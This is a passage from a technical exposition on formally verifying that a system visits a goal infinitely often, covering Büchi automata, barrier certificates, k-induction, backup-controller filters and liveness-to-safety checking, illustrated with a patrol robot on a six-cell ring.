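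- an alphabet Σ, whose letters here are the possible labels, such as {A} and ∅;
- a finite set Q of states, some of which are initial;
- a transition function δ, which gives the set of possible next states δ(q, σ) for each state q and letter σ;
- a set α ⊆ Q of accepting states.

A run of the automaton on an infinite word σ₁σ₂σ₃… is a sequence of states q₀, q₁, q₂, … that starts in an initial state and has each qᵢ₊₁ in δ(qᵢ, σᵢ₊₁). The run is accepting if it visits α infinitely often. The automaton accepts a word if at least one of its runs on that word is accepting. The automaton is deterministic if it has a single initial state and exactly one next state for each state and letter. It then has exactly one run on each word.

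A Büchi automaton can express GF C with two states. It moves to the accepting state whenever it reads a label with C, and to the non-accepting state otherwise.

Esparza and Blondin (2023) point out in *Automata Theory* that a device running a Büchi automaton could accept or reject its input only after infinite time. They instead treat automata as data structures, which let algorithms work on finite descriptions of infinite sets.

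### An automaton for the round

The automaton for the patrol waits for A, then for B, then for C, and then starts again. It begins in state a.

| State | Label it looks for | Next state if the label is there | Next state otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: A is due | A | b | a |
| b: B is due | B | c | b |
| c: C is due | C | d | c |
| d: round complete | A | b | a |

Only d is accepting. Each label leads from d to the same state as it does from a, and d serves only to mark the end of a round. The automaton always leaves d on the next label.

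This automaton accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the plain patrol. If it visits d infinitely often, it must read an A, a B and a C between each visit and the next, so all three occur infinitely often. If all three occur infinitely often, the automaton never waits forever for the next sub-goal, so it keeps returning to d. It also accepts the anticlockwise robot, because it ignores sub-goals that are not due. That robot takes two laps to complete one round of the automaton.

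The state d is needed because the automaton must not be able to wait in an accepting state. Without d, reading C in state c could lead straight back to a, and a could be the accepting state, since the automaton returns to it after every round. But the automaton can also stay in a. If a robot completes one round and then breaks down in cell 5, the automaton stays in a forever. This counts as infinitely many visits to an accepting state, so the automaton would accept a robot that has stopped. Making c accepting instead would accept the faulty robot, since the automaton stays in c while that robot waits forever in cell 3.

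The automaton needs the extra state because its acceptance condition is on states. Casares (2025), in *Transition-based vs stated-based acceptance for automata over infinite words*, argues for marking transitions instead. If the transition from c to a is marked as accepting, three states are enough, because the automaton does not take that transition while it waits. Relabelling can turn any automaton with accepting states into one with accepting transitions, without adding states. The reverse conversion may need extra states, and finding the smallest number while keeping the automaton's structure is NP-complete.

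To enforce the strict order, the automaton needs one more state, a non-accepting one that it can never leave once entered. It enters this state whenever the robot arrives at a sub-goal that is not due. Avoiding this state is the safety part of the specification, and returning to d infinitely often is the liveness part.

### Several accepting sets and the counter

A generalised Büchi automaton can also describe the plain patrol, without ordering the sub-goals. It has several accepting sets α₁, …, αₖ, and a run is accepting if it visits each set infinitely often. If the states are the cells of the ring, the accepting sets for the patrol are {0}, {2} and {4}. Translations from LTL usually produce automata of this kind, with one accepting set for each "eventually" or "until" in the formula, so that an accepting run cannot postpone any of them forever.

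Most later steps are simpler with a single accepting set. Intersecting the sets does not work, because the robot would then have to be in cells 0, 2 and 4 at once. Kupferman illustrates the same mistake with two automata that both accept the word aaa…. One is in its accepting state at even times and the other at odd times. If a pair of states in their product is accepting only when both states are, the product accepts no words.

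A counter solves this by recording which set must be visited next. The new automaton consists of k copies of the original, numbered 1 to k, and starts in copy 1. In copy i, it moves as before until it is in a state of αᵢ. Its next step then leads to copy i + 1, or to copy 1 if i = k. The accepting states are the states of α₁ in copy 1.

The run leaves such a state for copy 2 at its next step, and it can return to copy 1 only by visiting α₂, …, αₖ in turn. Infinitely many accepting visits therefore imply infinitely many visits to every set. Conversely, if the run visits every set infinitely often, it makes infinitely many accepting visits. The counter does not advance when the run visits a set that is not due, but the run always visits that set again once it is due.

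On the ring, the working robot passes through the following pairs of cell and copy:

(0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 3), (5, 1), (0, 1), …

The pair (0, 1) is accepting and recurs every six steps. The counter does the same job as the states a, b and c. It tracks the sub-goals in a fixed order, but the robot can visit them in any order. The counter increases the number of states only modestly, since an automaton with n states and k accepting sets becomes one with at most kn states.

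### The ring and the automaton side by side

We check the robot against the automaton by running the two together as a product. Each product state is a pair (s, q), where s is a system state and q is the state the automaton reaches after reading the label of s. The pair (s, q) can step to (s′, q′) if the system can step from s to s′ and the automaton can step from q to q′ on the label of s′. A pair (s, q) is accepting if q is accepting.

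The robot starts in cell 0, and the automaton reads {A} there and moves from a to b. The product therefore starts in (0, b). One round of the working robot looks like this:

| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Label | {A} | ∅ | {B} | ∅ | {C} | ∅ | {A} |
| Automaton state | b | b | c | c | d | a | b |

At time 6 the product returns to (0, b). Six cells and four automaton states make 24 possible pairs, but the working robot reaches only these six, and it passes through the accepting pair (4, d) in every round. The faulty robot reaches the same six pairs but can also step from (3, c) to itself. If it repeats that step forever, it never reaches (4, d) again.

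The product reduces the requirement about three sub-goals to one about a single set of states, the accepting pairs. Because the automaton is deterministic, the robot satisfies the patrol requirement exactly when every run of the product visits this set infinitely often. If the product is finite, a graph search can decide this.

### What a deterministic automaton cannot express

Recurrence suits deterministic Büchi automata particularly well. By Landweber's theorem, which Kupferman and Casares both present, a deterministic Büchi automaton can recognise a set of infinite words exactly when there is a regular set R of finite words (one that an ordinary finite automaton recognises) such that the set consists of all infinite words with infinitely many beginnings in R. Manna and Pnueli define recurrence in the same form. For the patrol, R is the set of finite words that end with the completion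 of a round.

Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express persistence properties such as FG ¬C, by the same argument used against the monitor that could revise its verdict. Suppose a deterministic Büchi automaton accepted exactly the traces of FG ¬C. After any finite prefix, reading enough labels without C would bring it to an accepting state. Adding one C after each such visit produces a trace with infinitely many Cs. The automaton wrongly accepts this trace, because its only run on it visits accepting states infinitely often.

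GF C has a deterministic Büchi automaton with two states, but its negation has no deterministic Büchi automaton of any size. Swapping the accepting and non-accepting states of the automaton for GF C does not produce one for the negation. The swapped automaton accepts every trace in which C is false infinitely often, and some of these traces also satisfy GF C, such as one in which C is true at every second step.

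One of the two ways round this is to change the acceptance condition. A co-Büchi automaton accepts a run if the run visits α only finitely often, so the two-state automaton for GF C, read as a co-Büchi automaton, accepts exactly the traces of FG ¬C. But deterministic co-Büchi automata cannot express GF C. Richer acceptance conditions can express both formulas. A Rabin automaton, for example, has pairs of sets and accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits one set infinitely often and the other only finitely often.

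The other way is to allow choices. A nondeterministic Büchi automaton for FG ¬C starts in a state where it can read anything. At any step it may move to an accepting state, where it can stay only as long as it reads no C. This move represents a guess that the robot has visited C for the last time. A word needs only one accepting run, so the automaton accepts exactly the traces on which some guess is right.

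This automaton makes one choice and has none afterwards, which makes it limit-deterministic. *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (Esparza, Křetínský and colleagues, 2017) defines a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton as one with a set of states that it never leaves after entering. Every move within this set is deterministic, and the set contains all the accepting transitions. Such automata can express everything that nondeterministic Büchi automata can.

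A deterministic Büchi automaton can express the patrol itself, but it may not be able to express a patrol with an assumption. The requirement "if the door opens infinitely often, the robot visits C infinitely often" is equivalent to FG ¬open ∨ GF C. If the robot never visits C, the door must eventually stay closed forever. This is a persistence requirement, so no deterministic Büchi automaton can express the full formula. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton can express it by guessing either that the door has opened for the last time or that the robot will visit C infinitely often.

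Researchers introduced limit-deterministic automata for random systems. Unrestricted guessing is a problem in these systems because the automaton has to choose before the next random outcome is known, and a choice that suits one continuation can be wrong for another. For FG ¬C in a system with finitely many states, the automaton can avoid this by delaying its guess. A random run almost surely ends up in a part of the system that it never leaves, and by then it is clear whether C can still occur. The same property makes limit-deterministic automata useful in machine learning, where visits to accepting states can be rewarded. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses them to represent LTL specifications. Building controllers that must respond to an opponent requires more determinism, so Esparza and colleagues further translate them into fully deterministic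 automata with another acceptance condition. In the worst case, the size of the resulting automaton is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

### An automaton for the violations

The natural translation of a general LTL formula gives a nondeterministic automaton, which complicates the product. The system is correct if, for each of its runs, the automaton has some accepting run on the trace. A rejecting run of the product therefore doesn't show that the system is incorrect, since another run of the automaton might accept the same trace.

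Verification tools avoid the difficulty by building an automaton for the violations. According to lecture slides from TU Graz (2023), the tool negates the formula, translates the negation into a Büchi automaton, combines it with the system, and checks whether the combination accepts any word. If it accepts none, the system is correct; otherwise, there is a counterexample in the form of a lasso. The automaton's choices are not a problem here, because a single accepting run of the combination is enough to demonstrate a fault.

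Negating the formula first also avoids having to build an automaton for the requirement and then complement it, which can greatly increase the number of states. Kupferman presents automata with n + 1 states whose complements need at least n! states. For n = 10, the automaton has 11 states and its complement needs more than 3.6 million. Complementing a deterministic Büchi automaton adds far fewer states. Two copies of the original are enough, with the accepting states left out of the second. The new automaton moves to the second copy when it guesses that the original has visited an accepting state for the last time. For the four-state automaton for the round, this gives seven states.

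The negation of the patrol is

FG ¬A ∨ FG ¬B ∨ FG ¬C,

which has an even smaller automaton, with five states. It starts in a state called "watching", where it can read anything. On a label without A it may move to the state "no more A", and there are corresponding states for B and C. These three states are accepting. The automaton stays in "no more A" until it reads an A, which sends it to a state called "refuted" that it never leaves.

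In the product with the faulty robot, the automaton can move to "no more C" when the robot enters cell 3. If the robot then stays in cell 3 forever, the automaton stays in "no more C" forever, and the product accepts the run 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, …, which is a counterexample. With the working robot, moving to "no more C" always fails because the robot always returns to C. Even if the automaton moves just after a visit to C, it can stay in "no more C" only while the robot passes through cells 5, 0, 1, 2 and 3, before the robot reaches C again in cell 4.

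To prove a system correct with the violation automaton, one has to show that every run of the product visits accepting states only finitely often. Murali, Trivedi and Zamani (2023), in *Co-Büchi Barrier Certificates for Discrete-time Dynamical Systems*, describe this as reinterpreting the automaton as a universal co-Büchi automaton, which accepts a word if all its runs on that word visit accepting states only finitely often. With the same states and transitions, the reinterpreted automaton accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the original requirement.

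"Only finitely often" is a persistence requirement, which no finite observation can confirm or refute. Murali and colleagues therefore prove the stronger property that, for some fixed k, no run makes more than k accepting visits. This is a safety property, and if they cannot prove it for one k, they try a larger one. For the working robot, k = 5 is enough because no guess survives for more than five cells. For the system whose gaps keep growing, no k is enough. A guess made just after the k-th visit to the goal survives for k + 1 steps, so each run of the product makes finitely many accepting visits, but the number of visits has no upper bound across runs.

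## Why an invariant alone cannot prove the next visit

We still have to prove that every run of the product keeps returning to an accepting pair. The standard way to prove something about all runs is to find an inductive invariant. This works well for safety properties, but no invariant can prove recurrence on its own.

### Inductive invariants and barrier certificates

Suppose a system must never enter certain unsafe states. An inductive invariant that proves this is a set I of states with three properties:

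1. Every initial state is in I.
2. No unsafe state is in I.
3. If a state is in I, every state that one step can lead to is also in I.

Every run starts in I by the first condition and remains in I after every step by the third. No state in I is unsafe, by the second condition, so the run never reaches an unsafe state. The conclusion covers every infinite run, but the checks involve only single states and single steps.

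For example, we can prove that the faulty robot never visits its sub-goals out of order. The unsafe pairs are those in which the strict-order automaton is in its trap, the state that it can never leave. The set of all other pairs seems an obvious choice for I, but it fails the third condition. It contains (1, c), where the robot is in cell 1 and C is due, and the next step takes the robot to B too early. No run ever reaches (1, c), but the condition applies to every state in I, reachable or not. A smaller set works:

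(0, b), (1, b), (2, c), (3, c), (4, d), (5, a).

The set contains the initial pair (0, b) and no pair with the trap. All seven steps possible from its pairs, including the wait in cell 3, stay in the set.

If the states are positions and speeds, nobody can list them, so the set has to come from a formula. Prajna and Jadbabaie proposed barrier certificates for this purpose in 2004. A barrier certificate is a real-valued function B on states, and the invariant is the set where B is at most 0. Murali, Oumer and Zamani (2025), in *Control Closure Certificates*, give the conditions for a system with a controller. Without the controller they become:

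- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0 for every state x′ that one step from x can lead to.

Many papers use a stricter third condition, under which B may not rise on any step. In the growing-gap system, where the k-th visit follows a countdown from k, we can use B(k, r) = r − k to prove that the countdown r never exceeds k. B starts at 0, and each countdown step lowers it by one. The step after a visit leads to (k + 1, k + 1), which raises B from −k to 0. B therefore never becomes positive, but it fails the stricter condition because it rises after each visit.

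Another function, equal to 0 on all reachable states and 1 on all others, meets even the stricter condition whenever the system is safe. Murali and colleagues use it to prove that every safe system that moves in discrete steps has a barrier certificate. It has little practical use, because writing it down requires already knowing the reachable states. Stricter conditions are popular because they make it easier to search for a certificate. *Vector Certificates for ω-regular Specifications* (Oumer, Murali and Zamani, 2026) requires B(x′) ≤ λB(x) for some constant λ > 0. Once λ is fixed, this condition is linear in the unknown coefficients of B, so optimization software can look for a suitable polynomial of a given degree.

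A failed search for a polynomial invariant is inconclusive, since a polynomial of higher degree might have worked. For recurrence, even a successful search is not enough, because an invariant alone cannot prove that the agent will visit the sub-goal again.

### A step that waits

Suppose someone chooses any unsafe set they like and proposes a rule of the form "if B satisfies the three conditions, the system visits the goal set infinitely often". We take any system that satisfies recurrence, with any B that satisfies the conditions, and change it as follows.

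1. Choose a reachable state s outside the goal set.
2. Remove all the steps from s and put in a single step from s to itself.
3. The initial and unsafe states are the same as before, so the first two conditions still hold.
4. The third condition still holds for steps from other states, which have not changed. For the new step it requires that if B(s) ≤ 0, then B(s) ≤ 0, which is true for any B.
5. The changed system can still reach s, because a run's first arrival at s uses only steps from other states. It then stays in s forever and never visits the goal again.

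B satisfies all three conditions for the changed system, but recurrence fails, so the proposed rule is unsound. Requiring that B never rise doesn't help, because a step from s back to s leaves B unchanged.

On the ring, with s in cell 3, the change produces a robot that goes to cell 3 and stays there. Adding the waiting step without removing the old one produces the faulty robot. The six pairs above are an invariant for all three robots, including the working one. The working and faulty robots can reach exactly these pairs, so even the strongest invariant cannot distinguish a robot that satisfies the patrol from one that may not.

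Invariants are still useful in liveness proofs. For the working robot, we can complete the proof by adding the fact that cell 3 leads only to cell 4, and similar facts about the other cells. But the three conditions don't include these added facts, and the waiting step makes one of the added facts false.

The argument assumes that some reachable state lies outside the goal set and that the rule uses only the three conditions on the system's own states. If either assumption fails, the argument may not apply.

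### An agent that never leaves its goal

An invariant suffices if every reachable state is in the goal set, because there is then no reachable state outside the goal where the waiting step could be added. When the invariant I lies inside the goal set, every run is at the goal at all times, and therefore infinitely often. This proves recurrence for a robot that stays parked on its charger.

An invariant alone cannot prove that the robot visits cells 0 and 2 infinitely often, because the robot cannot be in both cells at once and has to keep leaving each of them. Using the product doesn't help, even though it has only one accepting set, because the automaton never stays in state d.

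### Adding a timer

An invariant can prove bounded return if the state includes a timer, such as the monitor's counter t of consecutive states without C. The unsafe states are then those with t = 6. For the working robot, let v be the number of clockwise steps from C to the robot's cell, which is 0 in cell 4 and 5 in cell 3. The invariant is t ≤ v. It holds at the start, when t is 1 and v is 2. Each step raises both by one, except the step into cell 4, which resets both to 0. Since v never exceeds 5, t never reaches 6.

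This invariant does distinguish the two robots. When the faulty robot waits in cell 3, its timer can go from 5 to 6, so the step leads to a different state, which is outside the invariant. The argument about waiting would apply only if the timer could also stop, and the proof assumes it never does. In *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, Henzinger (1992) makes a similar point about real-time requirements in general. He writes that a requirement to respond within a fixed time has many characteristics of safety, and he attributes this to the implicit "liveliness" of time.

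The method requires a value of T, and a finite system that satisfies recurrence always has one. But the growing-gap system has no such T. Someone who tries T = 10, then 100, then 1,000 will fail each time without learning whether a larger T would work. Finite systems also allow other additions to the state, such as a saved copy of an earlier state.

One repair is for the system to set a new limit N at each visit on the number of states before the next visit, with t ≤ N as the invariant. In the growing-gap system, N is 1 at the start and k + 1 after the visit at (k, 0). This proves recurrence as long as N stays fixed between visits. If N could change between visits, a robot waiting in cell 3 could raise it by one at every step and keep t ≤ N true forever. With N fixed, N − t is a whole number that falls by one at every step that does not reach the goal and cannot go below zero. N − t is therefore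 a ranking function, which an invariant alone does not provide.

### Looking k steps ahead

Another way to strengthen an invariant is to check several steps together. Ordinary induction shows that if a property holds in one state, it holds in the next. With k-induction, one shows that if the property holds in k consecutive states, it holds in the next, and separately checks the first k states of every run.

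k-induction can save the search for a smaller invariant. With k = 3, it proves that the working robot never causes the automaton to enter the trap, using just the property "not in the trap". The troublesome pair (1, c) can only follow (0, c), and no pair leads to (0, c), because an automaton that reads A ends in b or in the trap. The same kind of argument rules out the other troublesome pairs. No k is enough for the faulty robot, because it could wait in cell 3 for k steps with the wrong sub-goal due and then move on to C. No run gets into this situation, but k-induction cannot establish that.

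*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a similar extension for barrier certificates. The value may rise by a limited amount on each of up to k − 1 single steps, provided that it is no higher after k steps than it was at the start.

Proving safety by k-induction does not rule out waiting, however large k is, because a property that holds in state s still holds after the system waits there. To prove progress, the property must relate the current state to the state k steps later and require that some quantity has decreased.

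In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) applied k-induction in this way to a neural network they had trained by reinforcement learning to dock one spacecraft with another. Because the craft sometimes moves away from its target before it approaches, they required that after k steps either the distance to the target or the speed be lower by at least a fixed amount ε. If the distance never fell, the speed would have to keep falling by ε until it was negative, which is impossible. So the craft must move closer at some point.

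The original controller failed this test. In one counterexample, it moved steadily away from the target and turned round only after many steps. The researchers trained a smaller network with a reward that favoured a direct approach. They divided the range of positions and velocities into 71 regions, and a neural-network verifier confirmed the condition in all of them. The k needed ranged from 1 to 12 and averaged 5.

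A craft that stops away from its target would fail the condition for every k, so the proof goes beyond an invariant. But it doesn't show that the craft arrives, because distance and speed could alternately rise and fall, one increasing while the other decreases. Mandal and colleagues leave to future work a second condition, that a craft moving towards the target keeps getting closer. The first condition must also hold at every state on the way for the argument to work, but the checks covered only positions up to 25 metres from the target along each axis and a limited range of velocities, so an invariant would have to keep the craft within those limits.

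The same paper reports that another method did prove arrival. It trains a second neural network as a certificate, whose value must fall by at least a fixed amount at every step outside the goal region. This method checks only one step ahead.

### A barrier certificate that counts visits

The co-Büchi barrier certificates of Murali and colleagues add a counter to the barrier, so that it can limit the visits to a set V to at most k. Here V contains the accepting pairs of the product with the violation automaton. The function B(x, i) depends on the state x and on the number i of earlier visits to V, from 0 to k. It must satisfy four conditions:

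- B(x, 0) ≤ 0 for every initial state x.
- B(x, k) > 0 for every x in V.
- On a step from x outside V to x′, B(x′, i) ≤ B(x, i).
- On a step from x in V to x′, B(x′, i + 1) ≤ B(x, i), for every i below k.

The value starts at or below 0 and never rises as long as the counter increases after each visit. After k visits the counter is at k, and another visit would need a positive value, so no further visit can occur. With k = 0, the conditions are those of an ordinary barrier certificate for the unsafe set V. The search for k starts at 0 and stops at a preset maximum.

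For the requirement GF C on the ring, the counter is another kind of timer. It measures the time since the violation automaton guessed that the robot had left C permanently. The working robot's bound k = 5 corresponds to T = 6.

Murali and colleagues also prove that a certificate exists whenever the system visits V only finitely often. Their proof sets k to the largest number of visits from any reachable state, so it works only if there is a largest number. The proof does not cover a system whose runs each make finitely many visits but have no common bound. They acknowledge that using the method directly to prove that a set is visited infinitely often would require unbounded counters, which are poorly suited to automated search. This matters for controller design, because the deterministic automata used there can require some sets to be visited infinitely often and others only finitely often.

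### The missing quantity

*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* gives a different reason why barrier certificates are a poor fit for recurrence. It says they cover only a state and its immediate successors, while recurrence depends on what the system can reach over many steps. It recommends certificates on pairs of states instead.

Oumer and colleagues list the conditions for a barrier certificate and for a ranking function that proves recurrence. Both sets of conditions involve only a state and its successor, so checking one step at a time does not rule out a proof of recurrence. But only the ranking function must fall by at least a fixed amount η > 0 on every step from a state outside the goal, and it cannot go below zero. The waiting step violates the required decrease, since it would need B(s) ≤ B(s) − η. The methods with a timer or a counter also have a quantity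 that must fall, T − t or k − i.

Lamport's division between invariants for proving safety and decreasing measures for proving liveness was at first based on practical experience. In *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1986) set out to prove it from the structure of the Büchi automata that specify the two kinds of property.

### Enforcing the return with a backup controller

A designer who knows T can also make the system return in time by overriding its controller when necessary. In *Filtering for Liveness* (October 2026), van Wijk, Ong and colleagues developed a way to do this for systems that move continuously.

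Their method builds on control barrier functions. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) connected these functions with forward invariance in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*. A set is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it. A control barrier function h is at least 0 inside the set, which reverses the sign convention above. At each state, some control input must keep the rate of change of h at or above −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. So h may fall, but the maximum rate at which it may fall shrinks to 0 as h approaches 0. If the main controller proposes an input that violates this condition, a safety filter replaces it with the nearest input that meets the condition.

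Forward invariance can be too strict. Van Wijk and colleagues give the example of a drone that moves along a line at a speed of at most 1 and can determine its position only in the regions where sin x ≥ 0, which run from 0 to π, from 2π to 3π, and so on. It starts at 0 and must reach 9π/2. A filter that keeps the drone in the first region would never let it pass π. If the drone may leave for up to T = π time units, it can reach its target, but it must cross each gap at full speed because the gaps are π wide.

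*Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (Liu and Mallada, 2025) had already relaxed invariance in this way, allowing trajectories to leave a set if they return within a time τ. Its purpose was safety, which the return guarantees if no trajectory can get from the set to an unsafe state within τ. Its method checks whether a set has the return property, while van Wijk and colleagues wanted a filter that enforces it on an existing controller.

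Let C₀ be the set to which the system must return. Its backward reachable set R_T(C₀) contains all states from which some control brings the system into C₀ within time T. The theorem is that the system can be kept returning to C₀ within T, from every starting point in C₀, exactly when C₀ ⊆ R_T(C₀). If the system can keep returning from every state in C₀, it can return once from each, so C₀ ⊆ R_T(C₀). Conversely, if C₀ ⊆ R_T(C₀), some control brings the system from any state in C₀ back to C₀ within T, and the same reasoning applies again from the state it reaches, without end. On the ring, cell 4 is in R₆({4}) but not in R₅({4}), so the system can be kept returning to cell 4 within T = 6 but not within T = 5.

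The theorem concerns what control can achieve, so something still has to make the system return. If an operator chooses whether the faulty robot waits, the condition holds for cell 4 with T = 6, but the robot stays in cell 3 if the operator always chooses to wait.

Computing the backward reachable set is also difficult when a system has many variables. The filter therefore uses a single backup controller that can bring the system to C₀ in a time T_b shorter than T. It has two parts:

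- A control barrier function restricts the main controller to states from which the backup controller would have the system in C₀ after exactly T_b.
- A clock measures how long the system has been outside C₀ and resets when it returns. The main controller, with this restriction, operates until the clock reaches T − T_b. The backup controller then takes over and brings the system back within the remaining T_b.

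The first part is an invariant, which guarantees only that a return remains possible. The clock ensures that the return happens, because it keeps running while the system waits outside C₀, and the backup controller eventually takes over.

In a simulated test of the filter, a racing drone moving in a vertical plane had to fly through two gates and never go more than T = 6 seconds without at least one of seven beacons in its camera's view. T_b was 2.2 seconds, so the main controller could fly for up to 3.8 seconds without a beacon in view. The backup controller took over twice. Near the first gate the drone climbed and steadied itself to see a beacon, and near the second it descended to see another before flying through. The drone passed through both gates and met the time limit throughout.

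This was a single simulation in which the filter had an exact model of the drone. The set C₀ was a union of regions, one in front of each beacon, and the paper leaves out the detailed theory for unions. The requirement is weaker than requiring a patrol, because a drone that hovers in front of one beacon forever satisfies it. A patrol needs a time limit for each sub-goal, and an agent may be unable to meet all the limits together even if it can meet each one separately.

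## Finite systems and the search for a loop that misses a sub-goal

If a system has finitely many states, a computer can decide whether it visits a sub-goal infinitely often, and nobody has to invent a timer or a measure of progress. The computer searches for a reachable loop that misses the sub-goal. Such a loop is a counterexample, and if there is none, the system satisfies the requirement.

### Why it is enough to look for loops

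Suppose a run of a finite system violates GF C. After some point the run never visits C, and some state must occur twice after that point. The system can repeat the stretch between the two occurrences forever, as in the proof that a finite system has bounded gaps. The resulting run is a lasso whose loop misses C.

In a system with n states, the lasso needs at most n − 1 steps in its stem and n in its loop, because both can skip any detour that returns to the same state. On the faulty ring, the robot can go round all six cells or wait in cell 3, and every loop consists of one or both of these. Only a loop that just waits misses C, so the shortest violation is 0, 1, 2, 3 and then 3 forever. That loop also misses A and B.

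The same argument works for any LTL requirement when applied to the product of the system and the violation automaton. A violating run passes through accepting pairs infinitely often, so some accepting pair occurs twice. The system therefore violates the requirement exactly when the product has a reachable accepting pair on a loop.

### Searching the product

A depth-first search can find such a pair. It follows one path as far as possible, then backs up to the last pair with an untried step. Whenever it is about to back up from an accepting pair, it starts a second search there for a path back to the same pair. The second searches share one list of visited pairs and skip any pair already on it. Skipping these pairs is safe because if an earlier second search, started from an accepting pair t, had already visited a pair that leads back to the current one, then t would also lie on a loop,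 and that earlier search would have found it.

The product of the faulty ring and the violation automaton has at most 6 × 5 = 30 pairs. The main search might go through (0, watching), (1, watching), (2, watching) and (3, no more C). From there the robot can move to C, which contradicts the guess and leads to no further accepting pair. The search then backs up, and the second search starts from (3, no more C) and returns to it in one step, in which the robot waits. The main search's path is the stem of the lasso, and the second search's path is its loop.

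The search visits each pair at most twice, so the time grows in proportion to the number of pairs and steps. *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking* (Biere, Artho and Schuppan, 2002) gives the same linear time for checking a simple liveness property directly. But the number of states doubles with every on–off variable. With forty variables, two marks per state would fill about 275 gigabytes. Checkers for larger systems use formulas to describe whole sets of states instead of visiting states one at a time.

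### Computing with sets of states

Let Pre S be the set of states all of whose successors lie in S, and suppose every state has at least one successor. Safety needs only one repeated calculation with Pre. To find the states from which the system can never leave a safe set, start with Z as the set of all states and keep replacing it with

safe ∧ Pre Z

until it stops changing. The result is the greatest set Z with Z = safe ∧ Pre Z, and it is also the largest set inside the safe set that no step leaves. The system is safe if this set contains all its initial states.

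Recurrence needs one such calculation inside another. The states from which every run visits p infinitely often form the set

νZ. μY. (p ∧ Pre Z) ∨ Pre Y,

where ν stands for the greatest solution and μ for the least. For a fixed Z, the inner calculation starts with Y empty and keeps adding states. It first adds the p-states whose successors all lie in Z, then the states whose successors are all in Y already, and so on. The outer calculation then replaces Z with the final Y and starts again. After i rounds, Z contains exactly the states from which every run makes at least i visits to p.

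For C on the working ring, Z starts as all six cells. The inner calculation gives {4}, {3, 4}, {2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 3, 4}, {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} and finally all six cells. Z has not changed, so the answer is all six.

On the faulty ring, Y also starts with {4}. Cell 3 has two successors, 3 and 4, and cannot be added because cell 3 is not in Y. Y stays at {4}, which becomes the new Z. In the next round, cell 4 is removed because its successor, cell 5, is not in Z. Z is now empty, so no cell guarantees infinitely many visits to C.

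On a system with n states, the safety calculation takes at most about n rounds, while the nested calculation can take n rounds of n steps each. The nested calculation needs both its inner part, which ensures that the next visit comes, and its outer part, which ensures that the system can go on from there.

The intermediate sets are also useful in controller design, where Ait Si, Girard and Saoud (2026) use them to calculate how large a disturbance a controller can tolerate (*Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers*). When the task is to reach a target, all of a state's successors must lie in the set from the previous round, which is one step closer to the target. The guarantee still holds if the disturbance is too small to push them out of that set.

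### Turning the question into one about safety

Some tools check only safety properties, and users of a commercial tool usually cannot add a new algorithm to it. Biere, Artho and Schuppan therefore changed the system being checked rather than the tool.

1. At any step, the system may save a copy of the state it is leaving. It can do this only once.
2. A flag then records whether the system has been at C since the save, counting the saved state itself.
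3. A state is unsafe if a copy exists, the current state equals it, and the flag is still off.

The changed system can reach an unsafe state exactly when the original has a reachable loop that misses C. The state that will recur is not known in advance, but a safety checker considers every possible choice.

The ring has 6 states before the save. Afterwards, 6 current cells, 6 possible copies and 2 flag values make 72 combinations, so the total is at most 78 states. The general bound from Biere and colleagues, 2n(n + 1), would be 84 because they derive it for F p, where the flag must be tracked from the start.

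The working robot reaches 57 of the 78 states, none of them unsafe. The faulty robot reaches the same 57 and, by the path 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, one more. In that extra state, the robot is in cell 3, the copy is of cell 3, and the flag is off.

An invariant that distinguishes the working robot from the faulty one has to refer to the saved copy as well as the ring and the automaton. As long as a copy exists and the flag is off, the working robot is fewer clockwise steps from C than the saved cell is. It therefore cannot return to the saved cell without visiting C, because the two distances would then be equal. The faulty robot breaks this invariant by saving a copy in cell 3 and waiting there.

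The copy roughly squares the number of states, but a breadth-first search doesn't need many more rounds. If d steps are enough to get from any state to any other state reachable from it, then 4d + 3 steps are enough in the changed system. Biere and colleagues tried the method on the protocol that devices on a FireWire bus use to elect a leader. In the largest configuration, with four devices of two ports each, the safety version took 36 rounds and the ordinary liveness check took 129. But each round took longer in the safety version, and the whole check took 1,376 seconds, compared with 357 for the ordinary one. One advantage of the method is that a breadth-first search finds a shortest counterexample.

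Fairness assumptions are easy to add to the search. Each one gets a bit that records whether the loop contains a state that satisfies it, and a loop counts as a violation only if all the bits are on. On the ring, we could assume that the robot is outside cell 3 infinitely often. The loop in which the robot waits in cell 3 then never turns on the bit for this assumption, so the faulty robot passes. However, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of assumptions.

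Software verification now uses the translation too. In *Circuit-Based Program Verification*, Chien, Lee and colleagues (2026) translate C programs into circuits and pass them to hardware checkers. To check whether a program might run forever, their tool looks for a state that the program can revisit. The tool solved the second-most termination tasks when compared with five established verifiers on the benchmarks of a 2026 competition.

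### Avoiding the copy: k-liveness, FAIR and rlive

Later methods replace the copy with a series of checks of safety properties. They all work on the product with the violation automaton and try to show that accepting pairs occur only finitely often.

*A Liveness Checking Algorithm that Counts* (Claessen and Sörensson, 2012) proposed k-liveness. The method counts accepting visits and raises the limit k by one after each failure, as the later co-Büchi barrier certificates also do. A correct finite system always has a suitable k, because a run with more accepting visits than there are accepting pairs would repeat a pair and so contain a loop.

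With the working robot, the automaton can run for a million steps before it guesses that the robot has left C for the last time, so no fixed number of steps covers all the accepting visits. The method still succeeds at k = 5 because it counts visits rather than steps.

On the faulty robot it never succeeds, because waiting in cell 3 can produce any number of accepting visits. Claessen and Sörensson therefore recommend running a separate search for counterexamples alongside it. They also showed how to reduce the k that a proof needs. If a signal in a circuit can switch on but never off again, it must eventually stop changing, so the checker can ignore accepting visits before then.

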